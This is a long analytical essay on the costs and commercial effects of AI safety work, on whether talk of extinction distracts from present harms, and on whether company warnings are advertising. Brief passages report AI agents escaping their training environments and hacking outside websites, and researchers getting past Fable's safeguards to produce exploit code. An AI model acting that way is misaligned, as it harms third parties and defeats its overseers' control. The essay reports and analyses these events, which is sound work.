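Claude Fable 5, the June release, uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic reserved for approved organizations. Fable has extra classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a classifier is triggered, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, and in the rest Fable performed essentially as well as Mythos. Fable cost $10 and $50 per million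 tokens, less than half the price of Mythos Preview.

Users lose less from a weaker answer than from a refusal, and the filters let Anthropic sell the model sooner. Anthropic launched Fable with almost all biology queries blocked, which made it less useful to biologists. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that waiting for more precise filters would have delayed general release by weeks or months. By August 7, better classifiers had cut the number of biology queries sent to a weaker model by about 85 percent in Anthropic's tests. Queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so researchers could not use Fable for professional drug development without special access.

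Moving quickly also required more staff. In the month before launch, Anthropic moved people from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). This presumably delayed the other teams' work.

Three days after launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, and because Anthropic couldn't check nationality, it withdrew them for everyone. Fable came back on July 1, after 19 days. Anthropic said that every other model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The company still trained a new classifier, which stops the technique more than 99 percent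 of the time but also flags harmless requests more often during routine programming.

The government acted because it thought the safeguards had failed, so Anthropic's caution does not account for all 19 days. A developer with weaker safeguards might have launched earlier and then faced a longer suspension. Strong safeguards may therefore save time when a government is willing to take a model off the market.

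Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic had secretly limited Fable's usefulness for AI research, which has little to do with weapons or hacking, and reversed the policy within about a day of the launch. Hidden limits are especially awkward for customers, who can't tell whether a poor answer reflects the model's ability or a deliberate restriction.

### Alignment methods that made products better

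Some methods that researchers developed to align AI have made it much more useful. The best-known is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and the developer trains the main model to give answers that the second model rates highly. In 2022, OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Other tests showed that the method could also make a model worse at tasks such as translation.

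Developers often pursue safety and usefulness in the same stage of training. Huang and colleagues note that the Chinese company DeepSeek described the last stage of training its R1 reasoning model as making the model more helpful and more harmless while also refining its reasoning. There is no sensible way to divide the cost of that stage between safety and capabilities.

Skeptics reply that such work is itself capability research. If preference training turned an erratic text generator into a product that millions of people wanted, it also brought in the money to build larger models. On this view, the people who developed preference training sped up the AI race they were worried about.

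Much of this objection seems right. A company with no interest in catastrophic risk would surely still have adopted preference training, since customers like the results. It would have had little reason to build a filter for questions about pathogens, which makes the product no better for paying customers. The success of preference training is therefore weak evidence that catastrophic risk work pays for itself.

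The objection also weakens the complaint that safety work holds back one's own side in a race. If preference training was really capability research, the years researchers spent on it advanced competitive development rather than diverting them from it. The linear probes in Anthropic's filters are a less clear case. They came out of interpretability research and made a safeguard far cheaper to run, but they didn't make the model itself more capable.

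### What caution does to sales

Safeguards can make a sale possible. Anthropic had judged Mythos-class models too dangerous for general release, and The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5* described Fable as the company's way to earn money from them. Without filters, Anthropic would have had to either sell a model it considered dangerous or keep it off sale to the public.

There is less evidence that businesses choose Anthropic because of its concern for safety. On the first page of its registration statement, Anthropic says its status as a public benefit corporation reflects its commitment to safety. It also describes a trust that can elect most of the board and whose members have no financial stake in the company. This might reassure a bank worried about its supplier's conduct. But Anthropic also sells some of the best programming models, and its sales figures can't show whether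 customers chose it for those models or for its concern for safety.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that Anthropic wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible to investors, and that it understated its willingness to bear real costs for safety. If he is right, Anthropic's management doesn't expect shareholders to pay much extra for caution.

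One safety measure may already have hurt sales. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable and Mythos for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests, but some businesses have strict rules about who may hold their data. Mowshowitz listed data retention among the reasons for a weak third quarter, along with unpopular Opus models and strong competition from OpenAI. Revenue still grew 45 percent in those three months, to $16.8 billion. Nobody has published an estimate of how much of the shortfall came from the retention rule.

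Caution has had political consequences too. In the risk factors of its IPO filing, Anthropic warned that its positions on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). These could include investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts or staff visa decisions. Companies list every risk they can think of there, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning alone is weak evidence of harm, but Anthropic was already fighting the government in court.

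The dispute began when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. A divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

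Anthropic has lost federal customers, and the designation may also put off private ones. Anthropic told investors that customers might delay purchases, cancel them or demand extra protection in their contracts, whatever the courts decide. The passages Nolan quoted give no figure for lost sales. Anthropic's revenue kept growing quickly after February, so the damage can't have been overwhelming, though revenue might have grown faster without the dispute.

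This loss came from refusing to allow certain uses by customers, and not all of it should be attributed to catastrophic risk work. Domestic surveillance is a present harm, and so is much military misuse. A developer could spend heavily on preventing engineered pandemics and still accept the Pentagon's terms, while a company with no interest in extinction risk could object to surveillance and end up in the same court.

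### Who pays when a model misbehaves?

Whether customers will pay for safety depends partly on who bears the loss when something goes wrong. In Tsoy's October 2026 model of market incentives, one company supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as the travel agencies mentioned earlier. The agencies bear the losses from their chatbots' mistakes, and the supplier pays nothing directly.

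The supplier can still earn money from safety. It chooses how much to spend on safety training and then negotiates an access fee with each agency. Fewer accidents make the model worth more to an agency, so the agency will pay a higher fee. The supplier's share of the gain depends on its bargaining power.

Suppose a safety improvement costs the supplier $12 million and saves ten agencies $2 million each. The savings total $20 million, so the improvement is worth making. But if bargaining gives the supplier only half of the savings, it would collect $10 million and lose $2 million, so it doesn't make the improvement. The agencies would be better off if they jointly paid the supplier a few million more, but each negotiates separately and has no reason to pay for the others' benefit.

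Agencies can also do safety training of their own. If they do, the total level of safety each one reaches is

k = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

where:

- b is the size of the accident losses that more training could prevent.
- β measures how quickly additional training prevents them.
- A is how much an agency's profit falls when its costs rise.
- λ is the price of one more training example.

When β = 1, safety rises with the square root of accident losses (b), so agencies that face four times the losses choose twice as much safety.

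Competition affects safety through A. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. Part of its gain is therefore their loss, so agencies choosing together would spend less on safety. Let m be the number of agencies and let γ measure how similar their services are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for nearly identical. Tsoy's formulas imply that competition multiplies A by (2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ) compared with the choice that would maximize joint profits. For five agencies with γ = 0.5, the multiplier is 2.33. At β = 1, they reach a level of safety about 53 percent higher than they would jointly choose.

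Adding competitors does not necessarily make AI safer. In the model, having more agencies reduces each one's profit, so each is willing to spend less. Greater similarity between their services has a mixed effect. With two agencies and β = 1, safety falls by about 8 percent as γ rises from 0 to two-thirds, because margins shrink. Above two-thirds, it recovers slightly because taking customers from the other agency begins to matter more. But having more agencies encourages the supplier to invest, since a single improvement to its model benefits all of them.

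The mechanism relies on customers bearing losses they can foresee and price. Catastrophes, which Tsoy excludes, do not meet that condition. According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover one. A supplier therefore can't expect to recover what it spends on preventing catastrophes through access fees.

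## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

Many critics of catastrophic risk work study bias, surveillance or military AI, and they object that talk of extinction uses up attention those subjects need. They don't want to help AI companies go faster. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, 2023) gives an unusually full version of this argument. It argues that governments pass only so many laws each year and academics can't study everything. People also take cues from each other about what matters, so public attention tends to concentrate on a few subjects.

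Richards and colleagues also argued that making extinction a priority can get in the way of reducing known harms, while work on known harms does not get in the way of preventing extinction. Tools that stop scammers from using AI to manipulate people would presumably also help against a manipulative superintelligence, but predicting a superintelligence's tactics does little for people being scammed now. They objected to ranking extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority, but did not want research on it to stop.

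Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) have a different explanation for why extinction crowds out other subjects. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated decision-making, they blame expected-value calculations like Bostrom's. Under these calculations, a campaign against biased welfare software will always lose to a project credited with saving 100 million lives in expectation. They take long-term risks seriously and accept that the two kinds of research could inform each other, but they think this fails in practice because "one framework is designed to override the other". This is a good objection to ranking problems by such calculations, but plenty of people worry about extinction without using them. Someone who thinks AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone now alive can find that alarming without counting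 future generations.

Extinction may also be a comfortable subject for companies. In an Associated Press story that ABC News republished in September 2026, Sarah Shoker said that talk of extinction steers conversation away from data centers' environmental effects, hacking incidents, mass surveillance and warfare. She said of military AI that "these systems are already used to kill people". Loi and colleagues add that extinction doesn't threaten current profits, because the profits continue if AI stays under control and nobody is left to care about them if it doesn't. A ban on facial recognition, by contrast, would cost its sellers money right away. The argument doesn't require companies to be changing the subject on purpose.

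The distraction argument can also suit companies. Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, and Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, warned in November 2023 that speculative predictions could crowd out nearer problems. One item on Shoker's list, an AI agent that hacks an outside website, is a present harm that also demonstrates the loss of control that worries people who fear extinction.

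Talk of extinction distracts from present harms only if those harms get less attention than they would have otherwise. Showing that extinction gets a lot of attention is not enough. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* raises this problem for the related claim that talk of extinction fuels hype and investment, since ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear.

### Three experiments on individual concern

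The best direct test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), by two political scientists at the University of Zurich. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. The experiments had 3,000 American participants in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

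Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. The second read five about AI's immediate risks, the third read five about its benefits, and the control group read none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone or political slant would not affect the results.

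Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how likely AI was to cause each problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realized that this question could mix up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be, so in the second experiment they asked separately about likelihood within ten years and about impact if the harm occurred. In the third, they asked all three questions.

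The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings. The adjusted P value is roughly the chance of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
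| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
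| Likelihood of immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential risks and, if anything, slightly more worried about immediate ones. Six of the seven changes in worry about immediate risks were increases, though only the increase in the first experiment was statistically clear.

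The only evidence of distraction is a drop in the second experiment's impact ratings, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The drop did not reappear in the larger third experiment. A rough calculation from the unadjusted P values suggests that any fall in likelihood or impact ratings in the third experiment was at most about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. Participants in that experiment also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read.

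This is strong evidence against a simple version of the argument, in which a frightening story about extinction makes readers stop caring about bias or job losses. But each participant read five headlines once, which is very different from months of coverage. Participants also rated each risk separately, so they could give every risk a nine, whereas limited attention forces people to choose between subjects. Hoes and Gilardi collected some rankings, but their main test of distraction used the separate ratings.

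More importantly, the participants weren't editors, funders or legislators. A reader may care as much as ever about facial recognition but never hear of a wrongful arrest because an editor ran a warning about extinction instead. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as humanlike, also notes that the experiments don't show what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

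### What the news covers

Extinction gets less news coverage than the distraction argument suggests. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to find and classify harms in English-language news from six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. It found 12,385 articles that reported harms. In American outlets, 37.3 percent of these articles covered socioeconomic and environmental harms, 31.1 percent covered malicious use, 20.2 percent covered discrimination and toxic content, and 20.0 percent covered system safety, failures and limitations. An article could fall into several categories. The system safety category includes extinction, but also ordinary failures such as guardrails that users can easily break, so extinction's share must have been smaller than 20.0 percent.

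The same researchers' study of 27 countries, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), put existential risks in their own category, which ranked fifth of six, ahead of only environmental risks. Both studies relied on articles that a program could download, which excluded most paywalled journalism. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a content analysis of three leading American dailies, similarly found more emphasis on everyday uses and current impacts than on speculative futures.

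Coverage in early 2026 moved further toward present harms. In *Perceptions of AI*, Sanchis (2026) analyzed 6,006 articles from 500 outlets for the media-measurement firm CARMA. Loss of human oversight was the leading AI risk in 2025 coverage, but cybercrime, misinformation, autonomous weapons and surveillance overtook it in the first half of 2026. Stories about military AI surged after conflict broke out between the United States and Iran, so a real event could increase coverage of a present harm while warnings about extinction continued. The analysis stops in June, so it misses the surge in extinction coverage that Shoker criticized.

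Whether present harms are losing attention also depends on how attention is measured. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incidents in the AI Incident Database, a crowdsourced collection of media reports, rose by 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024. By October 2025, that year's count had passed the 2024 total. Yet the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* shows incidents falling as a share of all AI news. If incident stories double while AI news quadruples, their share of the coverage halves, even though the public sees more of them.

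Extinction probably doesn't take up most of the remaining coverage. Sanchis found that opportunities made up 67 percent of mentions of either opportunities or risks in early 2026, with productivity the leading theme. A researcher who wants more coverage of biased hiring software is competing mainly with stories about how AI helps businesses.

### Grants and laws

How institutions responded to two public statements in the spring of 2023 provides an early test. In March, an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful models, and in May, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. If these statements drew support away from work on present harms, some sign of it should have appeared in the following months.

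Grants showed no sign that talk of extinction was drawing money away from present harms. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. Its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, another critic of the industry, rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. These are a few grants from sympathetic funders, and some may have been in preparation before spring 2023, so they rule out a sudden collapse in funding but not a slower shift.

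Google searches followed a similar pattern, with more interest in "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" after that spring than in the months between ChatGPT's launch and the surge in extinction coverage. In a simple regression that controls for general interest in AI, searches about extinction were associated with slightly more interest in algorithmic bias, slightly less in AI ethics and moderately less in copyright. Most of these estimates can't be distinguished from zero, and some other event could have driven both kinds of search.

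The evidence from governments in 2023 is mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement as well as catastrophic risks. At the British government's AI Safety Summit the next month, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and only one with democracy, rights and fairness. The summit was a single meeting, though, and its organizers said that other international processes and national governments were better placed to handle present harms.

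Critics can reply that total funding is still lopsided. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes a similar complaint, that the alignment community is better at recruiting students and placing allies in influential jobs. But an imbalance doesn't mean that resources were diverted from present harms. A donor who wants to prevent extinction might otherwise have paid for pandemic preparedness, not for audits of hiring software.

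Influence over officials is a more likely source of diversion. Loi and colleagues point out that an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed a staff member with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's AI policy forums. A Senate office has few staff, so a fellow who specializes in one risk could plausibly affect which other risks the office studies. But the placement alone doesn't show that the office neglected any of them.

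Extinction did not dominate state AI legislation in the first half of 2026. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Brennen (2026) counted 109 new state AI laws by July 1. Fourteen dealt with companion chatbots, and at least six restricted health insurers' use of AI. On frontier models, Illinois legislators had passed a safety bill, and Connecticut had enacted whistleblower protections. Congress had also addressed a present harm in 2025 by passing the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes platforms remove nonconsensual intimate images, including deepfakes, as the start-up lobby group Engine notes in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026).

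The number of laws passed is a poor measure of how legislators spent their time. California needed two attempts to pass a law on catastrophic risk, and the hearings and negotiations probably took far more work than those for a typical chatbot disclosure rule. Still, states would hardly have passed so many laws about chatbots, insurers and pricing if extinction had taken up all of their legislators' attention.

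Brennen describes a near-total collapse in 2026 of one important group of protections, broad rules against algorithmic discrimination. Colorado had passed the leading example in 2024, a law requiring risk management programs and impact assessments. In May 2026, before the law took effect, the state replaced it with a weaker one based on notice and disclosure. Engine attributes the retreat to sustained legal and political pressure, including a lawsuit that the US Justice Department joined. Talk of extinction played no visible part in it.

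### Which warnings mobilize people?

Some people who fear extinction also want to talk about it less. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. This method forces people to choose between messages, while rating each message separately does not.

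Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death and engage more easily with dangers they can relate to their own lives. They also note that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

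This claim is about persuasion, and it differs from the distraction argument because a message can fail to move people without making them care less about anything else. The two claims are also in tension, since a message that people find uncompelling seems unlikely to displace their other concerns. Both could be true if editors and officials found extinction more interesting than the public did, but the test can't settle that because it covered only the public. It recorded which messages people said would make them act, not whether they signed a petition or called a legislator. It also measured only relative appeal, so the lowest-ranked theme might still motivate some people.

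Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concern about jobs and children will create demand for rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. The 2026 legislation partly supports this hope. Only California and New York enacted companion-chatbot laws in 2025, and 14 states followed with such laws or similar ones in 2026. But a rule that makes a chatbot identify itself as a machine does not stop a model from helping someone build a weapon. If legislators feel that they have now dealt with AI, concern about nearer harms may have drawn attention away from catastrophic ones. That would be the reverse of what Richards and colleagues feared, and it would count against the asymmetry they claim.

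### Shared measures and real conflicts

Competition for attention matters less when the two concerns need the same policies, as they often do. Bristow and colleagues observe that both camps worry about competitive pressure and weak accountability, and support many of the same proposals. Some present harms may also make catastrophe more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the political and social effects of existing AI could worsen other existential risks. Loi and colleagues describe one possible route, in which rights violations erode democracy and weakened democracies then fail to cooperate against larger threats.

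Incident reporting is a good example of a shared measure, since a regulator can handle reports of wrongful arrests and of escaped AI agents in much the same way. But a system that accepts only incidents large enough to meet California's definition of catastrophic risk will miss nearly all discrimination, so people concerned with present harms have good reason to care where the reporting threshold is set.

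The Illinois bill requires yearly third-party audits of large developers' safety practices from 2028. A bill that New York's Senate passed in 2026 would require independent audits of high-risk systems for discrimination. An auditor in either state needs access to the system and independence from the company that built it. But the tests differ, and a specialist in pathogens can't easily check whether a hiring program treats women fairly. Legislators can use the same legal framework for catastrophic risks and present harms, but they still have to pay for both kinds of expertise.

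Priorities conflict more sharply over open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run or modify. Restricting their release could keep dangerous capabilities from people who would remove the safeguards. Richards and colleagues warn that such restrictions could also hamper efforts to make AI transparent and prevent monopolies. An academic studying bias can examine an open-weight model directly, but needs a company's cooperation to examine a closed one. More public attention would not remove this conflict, because the same restriction helps with one problem and worsens the other.

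Work on catastrophic risk can also conflict with privacy. Anthropic keeps 30 days of traffic from Fable and Mythos, which may help it catch someone developing a weapon but also exposes ordinary users to leaks and government demands for their data. A shorter retention period would reduce that exposure but give investigators less time to connect that person's requests.

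## Are company warnings a form of advertising?

When an AI company says its product could end the human race, many people hear a sales pitch. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, wrote in a 2023 opinion piece for Undark that "doomsaying is great marketing." If AI is powerful enough to destroy humanity, the argument goes, a business or school without it will fall behind, and a government may feel it has to help its own companies build it before China's do. Calo was responding to the one-sentence statement on extinction that researchers and executives had signed that May. He thought most of the signatories were sincere, but that their fear was also good for business.

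A warning can advertise a company's character as well as its product. Anyone who believes AI is dangerous has a reason to buy from, invest in or work for a company that worries about it. Unlike the pitch Calo described, which only needs the product to seem powerful, this one works only if the company seems safer than its rivals. Lennard (2026) repeated the distraction argument in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, adding that executives "get incredibly rich" in the meantime. The accusation that companies want rules that shut out rivals is separate and depends on what they lobby for.

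Later events have weakened part of Calo's case. In 2023 he saw no obvious path from programs that predict text to AI that could get around every effort to contain it. By September 2026, AI agents at leading companies had escaped their training environments and hacked into outside websites, as ABC News reported. These incidents fall far short of extinction, but they give company warnings about loss of control a basis in real events.

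### Warnings before a share sale

The timing of the September 2026 warnings is the best circumstantial evidence that company warnings are a form of advertising. In essays, social media posts and speeches at the United Nations, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said that the most advanced models were dangerous and needed regulation and independent testing before release. Both companies were about to seek money from a nervous stock market, and the US midterm elections were weeks away. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News linked the warnings to both events. It said the companies saw the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer who had called for a pause in development, as a chance to present themselves as cautious market leaders.

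The companies disputed that their warnings were a form of advertising. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed out that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models, which is more expensive than writing an essay.

The timing would look more suspicious if nothing else had happened that month, but Coxon's resignation and the hacking incidents would have raised questions about safety whether or not anyone was selling shares. Preparing a large share sale also takes many months, so almost any warning in 2026 would have come shortly before one. The sale gives the companies a motive to warn and may explain how prominently they did it, but that doesn't mean they would have kept quiet otherwise.

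### Who pays for the warnings?

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, has dismissed calls for a slowdown as fearmongering by a "Doomer Industrial Complex". The phrase suggests a network of organizations that profit from fear of AI, as arms manufacturers profit from fear of war.

A funding network certainly exists. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of alignment research, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. The field's best-known funder therefore had a financial interest in a company that gains if customers value safety. This is probably the most useful fact for anyone making Sacks's argument.

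But Open Philanthropy has also given millions of dollars to the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. In November 2026 the center organized a public attack on Anthropic's safety reputation, a day before the company's shares were due to start trading. That is evidence against the idea that Moskovitz's grants were meant as advertising for Anthropic.

The word "industrial" also exaggerates the scale. By the rough estimate given earlier, the whole AI safety field costs less in a year than Anthropic spent on sales, marketing and partnerships in an average month of early 2026.

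Money could still bias the work even if nobody takes instructions from funders. An organization that exists to study a danger would struggle to raise funds if it found the danger was small, and people who expect to find no danger rarely start such an organization. Katja Grace, who runs a well-known survey of AI researchers, responded to concerns about her own funders in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She said that such work had been easy to fund, so there was little incentive to please anyone, and that much of the money was used to pay respondents, in order to reduce bias in who answered. This is a fair reply to the suspicion that she skews her results, but it doesn't explain why funders chose this survey over others.

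### Fear outside the companies

The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) thinks the whole charge is clearly false. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, he argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside, that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

Alexander relied mainly on Grace's 2024 survey for the first argument. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the survey as covering people who had published at top AI venues. Alexander said most were academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or an equally lasting and severe "disempowerment" of humanity, and 72 percent thought AI safety research should have a higher priority.

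Because "disempowerment" includes futures in which everybody survives, the question covers something close to existential risk, and a researcher who answers 10 percent is not predicting a 10 percent chance that everyone dies. Small changes in the question also change the answers. In the 2023 survey, respondents got different versions, and the share who gave at least a 10 percent chance ranged from 38 to 51 percent, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median was 5 percent when the question was about AI in general and 10 percent when it was about humans failing to control AI. Losing control is only one way for AI to cause a disaster, so the second figure should not be higher than the first, and the respondents were evidently giving rough impressions.

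Grace puts the response rate of the 2023 survey, which used very similar methods, at 15 percent. She had written to around 20,000 researchers and heard back from 2,778. With so many people not answering, the obvious suspicion is that worried researchers were keener to take part. Several details count against this:

- The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk.
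- About 95 percent of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few people left in annoyance at the questions on extinction.
- Only 10.3 percent said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs.
- Respondents who had given the subject little or no thought had the same median, 5 percent, as everyone else.

The last result is the most persuasive, since people who had barely considered the question are unlikely to have joined the survey to campaign about it. The survey is good evidence that concern is widespread among researchers, but much weaker evidence that their probabilities are right, because many respondents had given the question so little thought.

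A larger survey from the same year seems to show something very different. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes answers collected from 4,260 researchers in June and July 2024. When asked to say in their own words "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3 percent named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 10.6 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. On a separate question, 87 percent thought AI's benefits at least balanced its risks.

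O'Donovan and colleagues criticized the 2023 Grace survey for treating researchers as forecasters, which they think hides uncertainty, and for coming from an organization focused on existential risk. Their own sample has problems too. Of the 99,516 people they invited, 7.6 percent started the survey and about 4 percent gave usable answers.

The results can be reconciled. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10 percent and still name misinformation as the main worry because it is already happening. Another 4 percent of respondents named alignment and control, and some who named malicious use may have been thinking of engineered pandemics. But if more than half of researchers felt a 10 percent chance of catastrophe the way they would feel a 10 percent chance of cancer, more of them would presumably have mentioned it.

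Alexander's phrase "just as concerned" is too strong. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than the staff of frontier developers. Company researchers may know more, since they see models first, but they may also be more inclined to believe that their own work will transform the world. Opinion has probably moved since those interviews. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development.

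To rebut the advertising charge, Alexander only needs enough outsiders to be worried for reasons unrelated to share prices, even if they aren't equally worried, and he has plenty of examples. Yoshua Bengio, one of the inventors of deep learning, took up activism in 2023. Geoffrey Hinton, another of its inventors, left Google that year to warn about AI full-time. Alexander says that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, but this was true of Hinton only after he resigned. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, risking $2 million in equity. Coxon probably gave up millions by leaving Anthropic.

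But sincerity doesn't make these people independent of one another. The political scientist David Karpf, a critic of the industry, rejects the advertising charge in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (2026). He wrote that the insiders giving warnings believe what they say, but that this is no reason for anyone else to believe them. He pointed out that nearly the whole AI safety community also belongs to the Rationalist community, a movement devoted to clear thinking that has worried about superintelligence for many years. Ten people who took their view from the same essays are much weaker evidence than ten who reached it separately. Hinton and Bengio are harder to dismiss in this way because they made their names in mainstream research and changed their minds late in their careers.

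### Fears older than the companies

Alexander's second argument is his best. On October 27, 2013, Dario Amodei took part in a discussion of how to handle the risk from superintelligence, which has a surviving 62-page record. He didn't work in technology at the time, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In a July 2017 podcast, when he was an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he worried that an arms race would lead companies to neglect safety and hoped that they could cooperate. His 2026 proposal to slow down together is recognizably the same idea. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, months before OpenAI was founded, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

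These statements are very hard to explain as preparation for share sales in late 2026. They rule out the crudest version of the charge, that executives made up the danger to impress investors.

Amodei's record doesn't rule out a company making commercial use of a belief its founder already held, for example by letting a marketing team decide when to mention it. It also isn't evidence that other AI leaders share his concern. Alexander quotes a *New Yorker* article in which Page Hedley, a policy adviser whom Amodei hired in 2017, recalled proposing a coalition of AI companies to avoid a catastrophic race. By Hedley's account, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. If his account is accurate, two leaders of the same company heard the same warning and had very different interests in it.

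### How well has the supposed plan worked?

Most companies try to stop customers from associating their products with death. A company that only wanted to look powerful could have published its test scores without mentioning extinction. If the warnings are a plan to win customers and political favor, much of that plan has gone wrong. President Trump has called the danger a hoax designed to help China. The government's export controls took Claude Fable 5 off the market for 19 days, and Anthropic has warned investors of political backlash in a filing.

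Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview better supports the view that warnings are a form of advertising. When Anthropic withheld the model from the public in April 2026 because of its hacking abilities, it also made those abilities known to large companies around the world. Anthropic gave up some sales, and the security problem it had found was real, but the decision was also good publicity.

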